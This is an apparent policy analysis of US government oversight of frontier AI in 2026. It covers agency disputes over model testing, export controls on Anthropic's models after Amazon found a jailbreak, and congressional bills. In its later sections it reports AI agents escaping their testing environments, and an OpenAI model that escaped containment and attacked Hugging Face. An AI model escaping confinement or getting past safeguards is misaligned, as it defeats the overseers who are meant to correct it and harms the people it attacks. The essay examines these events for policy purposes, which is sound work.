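The NSA has the advantage of employing people who break into networks for a living. They also know from secret reporting what foreign hackers can already do, so they can judge whether a model would add to those abilities. A civilian tester can establish that a model solves a difficult hacking puzzle but may not know whether Chinese hackers solved it years ago. Secrecy also helps because a thorough hacking test produces working attacks that nobody should publish before software makers have fixed the flaws.

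The intelligence agencies also have far more money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for them. That is 900 times CAISI's yearly budget. The agencies want the chips mostly to use AI models rather than test them, but large-scale testing needs the same hardware.

Commerce's warning about cooperation was probably too strong. Anthropic had briefed security agencies on Mythos before announcing it, and the NSA was using the model within weeks. A company with large government contracts has little reason to refuse the NSA, though a developer with none might well prefer Commerce. Some intelligence officials wanted to secure cooperation by making testing compulsory, so the dispute over who should test models was partly about whether testing should be mandatory. MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce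 officials battle national security aides* (2026), which reposts much of the Post's reporting, quotes a source who called the choice between voluntary and mandatory testing "a topic of active debate".

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both kinds of agency involved. He said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking, and that the Commerce Department should also have a role, according to Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

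### Testers look for the dangers they know

The NSA's specialists are hackers, so it would mostly test models for hacking. Uren points out that AI companies also worry about models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which are outside the NSA's field. The NSA might pay little attention to a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology. CAISI is not a biology laboratory either, but it has a general remit and can bring in specialists from elsewhere in government. Uren concludes that the intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not be in charge of it.

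Each agency also has an interest in the result. The NSA wanted Mythos for its own operations, so it has a reason to keep dangerous capabilities available to itself, and perhaps to keep secret some of the software flaws a model finds. Commerce promotes American exports, so it has a reason not to find much wrong with American models. If both agencies test, each can notice problems the other would prefer to overlook, but only if they share their results.

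The 2 June order did not call for tests of whether a model obeys the people running it, and neither agency's main work gives it much reason to add them.

### What Trump assigned to the intelligence agencies

The 2 June order favoured the NSA by letting its director decide which models are advanced enough to test, while giving Commerce a consulting role. Trump then signed a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is dated 5 June, though Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, gives the date as 6 June. Trump gave the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review. He addressed the memorandum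 to 15 officials, including the Treasury secretary but not the commerce secretary, and it does not mention CAISI.

He also cancelled Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject, which had made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. This was a limited defeat for Commerce, because the new memorandum covers only the AI that military and intelligence agencies use and does not govern whether a model may be released to the public. But it sets up a second testing system with its own standards, a planned "test range" and joint exercises with willing companies. CAISI would have to compete with that system for the attention of the same engineers.

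The memorandum goes further than the 2 June order on one point, requiring AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllability" means that people can monitor and correct a system. Tests of controllability would be relevant to loss of control as well as misuse. But Trump's main concern seems to have been control by suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or change a model they depend on without the government's approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The memorandum thus made the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic a general rule.

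### How Amazon's warning took two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had heavy safeguards against hacking, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Another source told Axios that officials had explicitly approved the release after testing.

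Some officials had already lost trust in Anthropic over who was getting Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and the company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to the company said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

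Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

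Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles held an emergency meeting, and about six senior officials then spoke to Amodei in three calls, according to Politico, as cited by Digital Today. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

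Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut out everyone. A U.S. official told Axios that Lutnick had acted at Trump's direction (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). When Amodei called Lutnick back and said the models would have to come down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

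### The quarrel over who was in charge

Bessent and Cairncross already disagreed about their responsibilities, and the crisis deepened the disagreement. The first warning went to Treasury, which has no authority over AI testing, even though Cairncross's office was supposed to lead the response to dangerous cyber models. Treasury's chief information officer then joined the technical talks. Bessent was with Trump at the G7 summit in France while Cairncross held meetings in Washington.

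The White House had reasons for sending Jassy to Bessent. A source told Axios that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted Bessent "as a sober actor". Cairncross's office has only a few dozen staff, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, and had recently been busy drafting much of the 2 June order. But Bessent had no testers of his own, so he could only pass on the warning for others to check. With an agreed procedure, the report would have gone first to CAISI or the NSA, whose staff could have reproduced the jailbreak before anyone called Anthropic.

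### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Amazon's researchers had persuaded Fable to identify software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

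Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, soon asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions, the Miami Herald reported.

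David Sacks defended the administration, writing that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put keeping its product on sale ahead of safety. Officials could also argue that a small demonstration does not show the limit of what a jailbreak can do. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so even though older models can do the simple task in the demonstration, the method that got past the safeguards for it might also have worked for a much more dangerous one.

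Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it responds that Amazon's method got into this margin but no further. No tester had found a method that unlocked hacking in general. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument. Officials had heard of the problem only the day before, so a pause of a few days to check would have been defensible, but the case for an open-ended ban backed by criminal penalties is weaker.

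Accounts also differ on what the government's own testers found. The U.S. official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA both judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but still let one technique through. Neither the NSA nor CAISI, supposedly the open tester, published its results, so outsiders cannot check.

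### An export law becomes a licensing system

Governments use export controls mainly to keep weapons and related technology from adversaries. A 2018 law lets Commerce privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Its regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. By combining these rules, Lutnick could use export law to withdraw a product from Americans.

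Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the legal framework is plausible on its face, but it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. Fable's users never receive the model; they send questions to Anthropic's computers, which send back answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick's letter also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality.

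Commerce's most likely defence rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, giving it access resembles an export. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

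Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence behind the letter and the criteria for lifting the restrictions. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard. These are questions that a licensing law would normally settle in advance. The arrangement that grew up in June had some parts of a licensing system and lacked others:

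| Part of a licensing system | What existed in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A duty to get permission | Lutnick's letter, which applied to one company |
| Examiners | CAISI and the NSA, with several other offices in the talks |
| Partial approval | Selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Conditions | Anthropic's promises on security, future releases and reporting malicious activity |
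| Power to withdraw permission | Commerce kept the right to require a licence again |
| A published standard | None |
| A deadline for decisions | None |
| A hearing or appeal | None in the letter that ended the controls |

The administration did not need to send letters to other companies. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Another source called the result "a de-facto licensing regime," saying companies would not dare to defy the White House.

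The episode also complicated an assumption shared by both sides of the May dispute, that Commerce would be gentle with companies and the intelligence agencies strict. The NSA did press for controls, but Commerce had the legal power to impose them and used it more severely than anyone had used any power over a frontier model before. Which agency runs the tests matters less to a developer than what officials may do with a bad result, and in June the law gave officials little guidance on that.

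### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and Tom Brown, a co-founder with more technical expertise than Amodei's policy staff, went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced some users who had done nothing wrong.

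Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for their research. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back. Lutnick addressed his letter to Brown rather than to Amodei, who had clashed with the administration for months.

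When asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." According to Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, Brown was by then publicly praising Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick was describing the company's conduct, not its model's safety. Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism. The June settlement gave officials that power but did not include the protection.

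### Trump's technology allies fall out

Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks, who disliked Anthropic, also defended the emergency controls at first, writing that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court." But about two weeks later, after the White House had delayed OpenAI's model as well, he warned against departing from Trump's pro-innovation strategy.

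Investors worried about value and predictability. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that government-controlled delays were "hugely bearish" for the industry. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, favoured clear regulation but complained of "a moving target". This was a different objection from Sacks's. Investors can price in a known 30-day test, but not a telephone call that gives a company 90 minutes. But the AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos pointed out that under fixed rules, companies could train their models to do well on whatever benchmark the government chose.

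### CAISI moves towards the White House

Fall resigned as CAISI's director in July, three months after taking the job. MeriTalk reported that Arvind Raman, who runs the standards institute that CAISI is part of, became acting head. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

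In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of his new AI task force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Bessent are also on it (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The appointment gave the head of the intelligence agencies a leading role in AI policy, but it did not put him in charge of testing new models.

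A week later Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House was partly accepting Lutnick's offer, but Commerce, which was losing the officials, also had reason to present the move as its own idea.

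By November CAISSI still had its $10 million budget, no permanent head and no new published results. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political aides could now change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Other observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

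Events in the spring support the critics, because the White House reportedly removed a director and a web page even though the centre formally answered to Commerce. But those events also suggest that the centre had little independence left to lose, and testers who report directly to the White House may avoid the confusion of June, when the alarm went through Treasury. More money would help the centre run better tests but would not reassure the critics, who need to see whether it publishes a result that a company or the president would rather keep quiet.

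## Why did the alarms of summer and autumn 2026 not win over the president?

The Mythos tests showed officials what people could do with a powerful hacking model. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped containment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Until then, loss of control had been mostly a prediction that officials could dismiss as science fiction.

### How the July incident changed officials' worries

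According to Raw Story, The New York Times reported that unexpected AI failures over the summer unsettled some officials who had championed unregulated growth. They privately admitted that scenarios they used to laugh at no longer seemed far-fetched, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, dangerous uses of biology and interference with sensitive military systems.

Most of those examples could be misuse as easily as loss of control, so the account doesn't show that these officials had come to fear a machine takeover. Their views had probably changed less than that. After Mythos they already feared an AI that could break into a company's computers. The July attack involved a familiar kind of victim and damage, but this time it came from a model its makers had meant to confine.

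People also drew different lessons from it. Sriram Krishnan took it partly as a reason to build better American open models. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, treated such escapes as possible misconduct. He opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

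### Daily meetings and an unpublished framework

Senior officials met almost every day for much of the summer to work on possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Wiles and Bessent were the most senior advocates of some oversight, and The Information credits Wiles with coordinating the departments and agencies that dealt with AI.

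The New York Times found no single official in charge of coordinating AI policy. Marco Rubio, who is national security adviser as well as secretary of state, rarely took part, and the White House no longer had the adviser on cyber and emerging technology that it had under Biden. Several officials who worked on AI security had left in recent months. Wiles could still settle disputes between departments because the president listened to her, but she also had to run the rest of the White House and had no specialist staff of her own comparable to an agency's.

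In early August the White House finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before their developers deploy them. Axios reported that the text was still unpublished a month later. At about the same time, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker 2026) described the White House's work with the companies on secret safety measures. Members of Congress were already attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, and the technology companies were offering ideas that would let them keep getting federal contracts. The secret measures and the framework probably overlapped, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether they were the same.

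It is reasonable to keep detailed tests of hacking ability confidential, because they can guide attackers and companies can train their models to pass them. But neither reason applies to the rules for the reviews. Officials could have published which models they would review, how long they would take and what they would do with a bad result. The June order did not say what would follow a bad result, and outsiders could not tell whether the August framework did. Developers also could not check whether officials were treating their rivals the same way, which had been one of the main complaints about the export controls on Anthropic.

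Keeping the framework secret also helped politically. Trump was reluctant to admit there was a problem, and he would have had to defend a public framework. Because it was unpublished, officials could examine models while he went on saying that AI needed little supervision. By October, according to Curi's sources, the reviews managed within the Commerce Department had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

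At the start of September, officials were also still debating a more formal measure, a regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for them and can fine or expel those who break them. A federal agency supervises it. A version for AI could have given the government inspectors without a large new bureaucracy. David Sacks, still advising Trump from outside, opposed it and told a meeting of G20 ministers that "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI. Shortly before that meeting, a White House official had told Reuters that the United States would press the other members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development, even though the administration had not yet rejected the idea of creating one itself.

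### The September warnings and Trump's reply

On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to "pace the frontier", proposing that the industry slow down and admit outside safety inspectors. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk broadly supported parts of the plan. Raw Story reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned around the same time, warning that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

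In his first response, on 13 September, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China (PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). The next day he withdrew that concession in a series of posts on his social media platform, Truth Social. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", and compared it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He mockingly called Amodei a "perfect little angel" and called himself the "Hoax Buster".

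That week The Atlantic reported that the cabinet was split over the same question. According to Raw Story's summary, Wiles and Bessent were open to regulation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government not to interfere, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut ties with Anthropic over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Lutnick's reported position is hard to reconcile with the export controls he had signed in June.

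The September warnings were easier for Trump to dismiss than the April ones. Anthropic had backed its claims about Mythos with a model that other people could try, whereas the most prominent warnings in September were predictions. Giving up a job at a leading laboratory is good evidence that a researcher is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong about what machines will do by 2030. Trump already suspected the motives of AI safety advocates, so a company head's call to slow the whole industry was weak evidence to him. The July incident was much stronger evidence because it had actually happened, but Trump's posts discussed the people giving the warnings and did not address the incident.

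The proposed remedy had also become much more demanding. In April the worried officials wanted banks to repair their software, and even the June order called for only 30 days of early access from developers. Amodei was now asking for slower development of the technology Trump was relying on for growth.

### The case for Trump's position

Trump had several reasons, some of them more defensible than his posts. He most often cited competition with China. That argument is strongest against long or open-ended delays, and Amodei's plan would work only if Chinese developers also slowed down or the American lead was large enough to give some of it up. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose companies would both lose from a slowdown, were telling Trump directly that losing ground to China mattered more than domestic safeguards.

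At the United Nations later that month, Trump's stance looked less like a response to Chinese ambition. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Xi may not have meant what he said, and a country that is behind in AI gains when the one ahead slows down. But Trump could have used the talks that Bessent had led with China on AI safety and national security to test whether Beijing would accept limits that both sides could check.

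Trump did not give his economic reason in his posts. Insiders told The New York Times that his combative public stance came from anxiety about the markets and a fear that any pause in AI-driven growth could bring down the wider economy. Any president would have to take this concern seriously, because if investors have priced companies on the assumption that AI will keep improving quickly, an official slowdown could cause large losses, and ordinary people would bear part of them through their pensions and jobs. But the more the economy depends on AI, the more a serious accident would damage it, so fear of a crash is also a reason to prevent accidents. It supports inexpensive precautions such as testing, and counts only against measures that would slow the industry considerably.

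Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the government's personnel office and helps lead Trump's AI task force, gave the most careful defence of the policy. He told Curi that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that had unintended effects. AI laws do go out of date quickly, and one written in early 2025 would probably have done little to cover models that escape from test networks. But Congress can give an agency a general duty and let it update the technical standards, as it has done for aircraft and medicines, so the speed of change is a better argument against detailed statutes than against regulation in general.

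Kupor and other officials also believe that companies can police themselves effectively through independent audits whose results go directly to their boards. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so directors who learned of a serious danger and concealed it could face lawsuits and federal enforcement. The officials think this threat rivals traditional government oversight and would give directors a strong reason to read the audits. But securities law protects people who buy shares, and in most cases it requires a company to be truthful about a risk, not to remove it. A developer could tell investors that its model sometimes escapes the company's control and still release it.

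Even the boast about a high-IQ president reflects a recognisable theory of government, in which the executive keeps the power to act against a dangerous model but accepts no rules about when to use it. The June controls on Anthropic followed this approach. Such a system can respond quickly, but how well it works depends almost entirely on the judgement and attention of a few people.

### What Trump agreed to in September and October

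On 29 September, two weeks after the posts, Trump brought the heads of the large AI companies to the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page accord, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary and in effect a promise of self-policing. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Their refusal leaves a substantial gap, because the two companies supply much of the computing power on which other developers' models run, and Amazon had found the flaw in Anthropic's safeguards that set off the June crisis. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

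Trump also signed an executive order that day, separate from the accord (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was given 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition could matter more than the change of name, since a later law that used it would apply only to the systems it covered. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but Trump, who had just called an AI takeover a hoax, applied the term to every chatbot in the government.

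Trump gave the job of assessing the technology's dangers, which is separate from defining it, to a new task force. Semafor reported on 22 September that he was considering Bessent as AI czar (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'*). Three days later Trump ruled that out, saying Bessent was doing too well at Treasury to move (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*). On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it with Ferguson, Kupor and the Pentagon's Emil Michael.

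The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, a period that ends at the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Trump described its purpose as, first, making sure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. Kupor expects to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries first, and has suggested that the force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. That would suit dangers confined to one industry, such as attacks on banks, but no existing department is obviously responsible for dealing with a model that escapes from its developer.

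The summer and autumn measures put very different amounts of pressure on the companies:

| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review framework, August | Developers that choose to take part | Let officials examine some frontier models before deployment | No published consequence |
| Accord, 29 September | The companies that signed | Police themselves; no timeline | No penalty |
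| Executive order, 29 September | Federal agencies and the science adviser | Use the new term; draft a legal definition | A matter inside the government |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Its members | Coordinate the government's work and report within 120 days | It has no budget or legal authority of its own |
| FTC investigation | OpenAI, Anthropic and METR | Answer formal demands once the FTC issues them | The FTC can ask a court to enforce them |

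The FTC investigation is the only item in the table that can compel a developer to do anything, and Ferguson did not need a new AI law to begin it. His presence when the companies signed the accord may matter, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive customers and has long treated a broken public promise as deception. A signatory that openly ignored a specific commitment might therefore have a legal problem. But the accord is a single page without deadlines, so it contains little that is specific enough to break. Ferguson is also in the delicate position of investigating two companies whose cooperation his own task force needs.

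The accord still committed Trump to slightly more than his posts had. By inviting company heads to promise restraint, he conceded that there was something to restrain. But Anthropic signed it without getting the inspectors or the slower pace that Amodei had asked for.

### Wiles's departure

On 16 October Trump said there was "zero chance" that he would replace Wiles. On 3 November Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Wiles resigned two days later, and Stephen Miller took over on 9 November. *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026) cites sources who described the decision as mutual but driven by the election. One person who had spoken to Wiles said Trump "couldn't get it out of his head that she was to blame". She had disagreed with Trump about the war with Iran and about immigration enforcement, but the article does not connect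 her departure with AI.

The voluntary-testing camp lost Wiles, its most powerful member, for reasons unrelated to whether its policy was working. She was often the last person Trump consulted before a large decision. She had revived the testing order after he cancelled it, and officials who disagreed about AI could bring their disputes to her. The announcement of the Super Intelligence Force named Trump and Wiles as the people it would report to. Miller presumably took over her role there. He is publicly known for immigration and for hard-line loyalty to the president's agenda, which gives little idea of how he will treat model testing.

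His first reported intervention in the field was over personnel. Sean Cairncross left as National Cyber Director within two weeks of Miller's promotion, after a series of outages that included a nationwide halt to flights, a worldwide failure of Microsoft Outlook and disruption to the NSA's classified communications. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) reports that officials said they had no sign of a coordinated cyberattack. Accounts of his exit conflict, but the administration lost useful experience when he left, because he had held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders during the summer, after the export controls. Isenstadt and Curi say the earlier loss of his policy chief, Thomas Lind, also reduced the administration's technical expertise.

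Kirsten Davies, the acting director, came from the Pentagon, where she had been chief information officer for about a year. In March, her office there ordered Anthropic's products off the department's systems. She was carrying out Hegseth's decision, so the order shows little about her own view of AI, but the Pentagon had the worst relations with Anthropic of any part of the government. Cairncross's exit also removed one of the two White House officials who were due to supervise senior staff from the Commerce testing centre.

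The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, also lacked a permanent leader. Trump's nominee, the Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, refused at a Senate hearing on 19 November to answer questions about who had won the 2020 election. A Republican and a Democratic senator then said they would block a quick confirmation. That left no confirmed head in prospect at two of the civilian offices responsible for helping banks, hospitals and water companies if an AI model finds a flaw in their systems.

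Nobody had clearly succeeded Wiles on AI by late November, and The Information reported that the White House was moving to fill a "void". Clayton had the title of czar and a deadline, but he also had to coordinate the intelligence agencies. Bessent was still Treasury secretary and still sat on the task force, which made him the camp's strongest remaining figure. But he no longer had an ally controlling the president's schedule, and he had to make his case to Trump alongside Michael, whom Curi groups with Sacks among those wary of new rules.

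### Disbelief, self-interest or delegation?

Trump called the danger a hoax in the same months that his government reviewed frontier models, negotiated with China about AI safety and investigated companies over escaped agents. Three explanations are plausible, and all could be partly true.

Trump may not believe the warnings. His posts are direct evidence of that, and nothing he has done is inconsistent with doubting that AI could take over. It is less likely that he dismisses every AI danger, because he signed the June testing order and reportedly directed the controls on Anthropic, both of which concerned hacking. His dislike of the company may partly explain the controls. Most likely, he takes hacking seriously, at least when someone brings him a particular case, and regards talk of human extinction as a political attack.

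If the economic explanation is right, Trump's public statements are much weaker evidence of what he believes. Fear that a loss of confidence in AI could crash the markets would give him a reason to deny the danger whether or not he believed in it. It would also lead him to refuse a slowdown but tolerate quiet precautions that cost the companies little, which is close to what he did. But this explanation relies on unnamed insiders' accounts of his motives, and people who wanted more regulation had a reason to suggest that the stock market was the only obstacle.

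Electoral interest is a weaker explanation for Trump's position. Americans were becoming more anxious about AI safety, Curi wrote, and the companies' data centres were unpopular enough that officials wanted to keep them out of the G20 discussions. A politician thinking only of votes might have sounded more worried than Trump did. But electoral pressure may help explain the accord, which came five weeks before the midterms and let him show voters some concern about safety without imposing anything on the industry.

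Delegation best explains what the government did. Pantazi and colleagues describe Wiles as avoiding public confrontation, disagreeing in private and carrying out Trump's priorities without trying to restrain him. The government's unpublished reviews and voluntary commitments fit that approach. Trump seems to have come closer to tolerating the worried officials' efforts than to deciding to let them lead. He had said he knew nothing about Wiles's April meeting with Amodei, and he passed over Bessent when he chose an AI czar in the autumn.

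On this evidence, the market explanation best explains why Trump rejected a slowdown, and delegation best explains why the reviews continued anyway. His real opinion of the danger remains unclear. Miller's first months should help show how much the reviews depended on Wiles. If Commerce keeps examining new models before release, the practice has support beyond her, from the agencies, the companies or Trump himself. If the reviews lapse without any change in the technology, she was probably the one who kept them going.

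## How is Congress divided, and where do the populists stand?

Congress could give the White House's informal reviews of new models the force of law, but its members disagree about AI at least as much as the administration's officials do. Party does not reliably predict their positions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored one of the strictest bills. Democrats mostly agree that the matter is urgent, but Basu found in September that they did not agree on what to do. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

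### From a summit to a ban

Mike Johnson, the Louisiana Republican who is Speaker until January, largely decides what the House votes on. He told NBC in September that he would recall the House and hold a vote on AI "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not yet understand. He did not call the danger imaginary, but he rejected an emergency moratorium and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the big laboratories. His caution makes sense for a detailed technical law, but it is a poor reason to delay a duty to report accidents, which would give Congress some of the understanding he says it lacks. Three days after Johnson's NBC remarks, two Democrats, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and Don Beyer of Virginia, led a bipartisan appeal for immediate action (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House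 Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)).

Other senior Republicans were more willing to legislate than Johnson. John Thune, who leads the party in the Senate, has worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a narrow plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Thune and Klobuchar still seemed a long way from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would try to pass their own bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

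Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wants the Senate to set up a bipartisan select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas. Senators can support the committee without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which makes it easier to pass than a regulatory bill. Creating it would also delay the decision about which remedies to adopt.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have gone furthest, with a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. They announced it at the start of September, while the Senate was in recess (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A ban is the natural remedy for people who think nobody could control a superintelligence, because testing a finished model would come too late. But officials would have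 to judge before training whether a model would be superintelligent, and the law would not reach developers abroad.

### Hawley's worry is older than Mythos

Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk" in September 2026, but his interest predates that year's events. In 2023, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, published a framework that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. The version from Blumenthal's office gives GPT-4 as an example.

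In September 2025 the two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would do the testing. The bill would also require the department to prepare options for a future in which superintelligence seems likely, "including potential nationalization". Few proposals from either party have included the possibility of so much government control of an industry.

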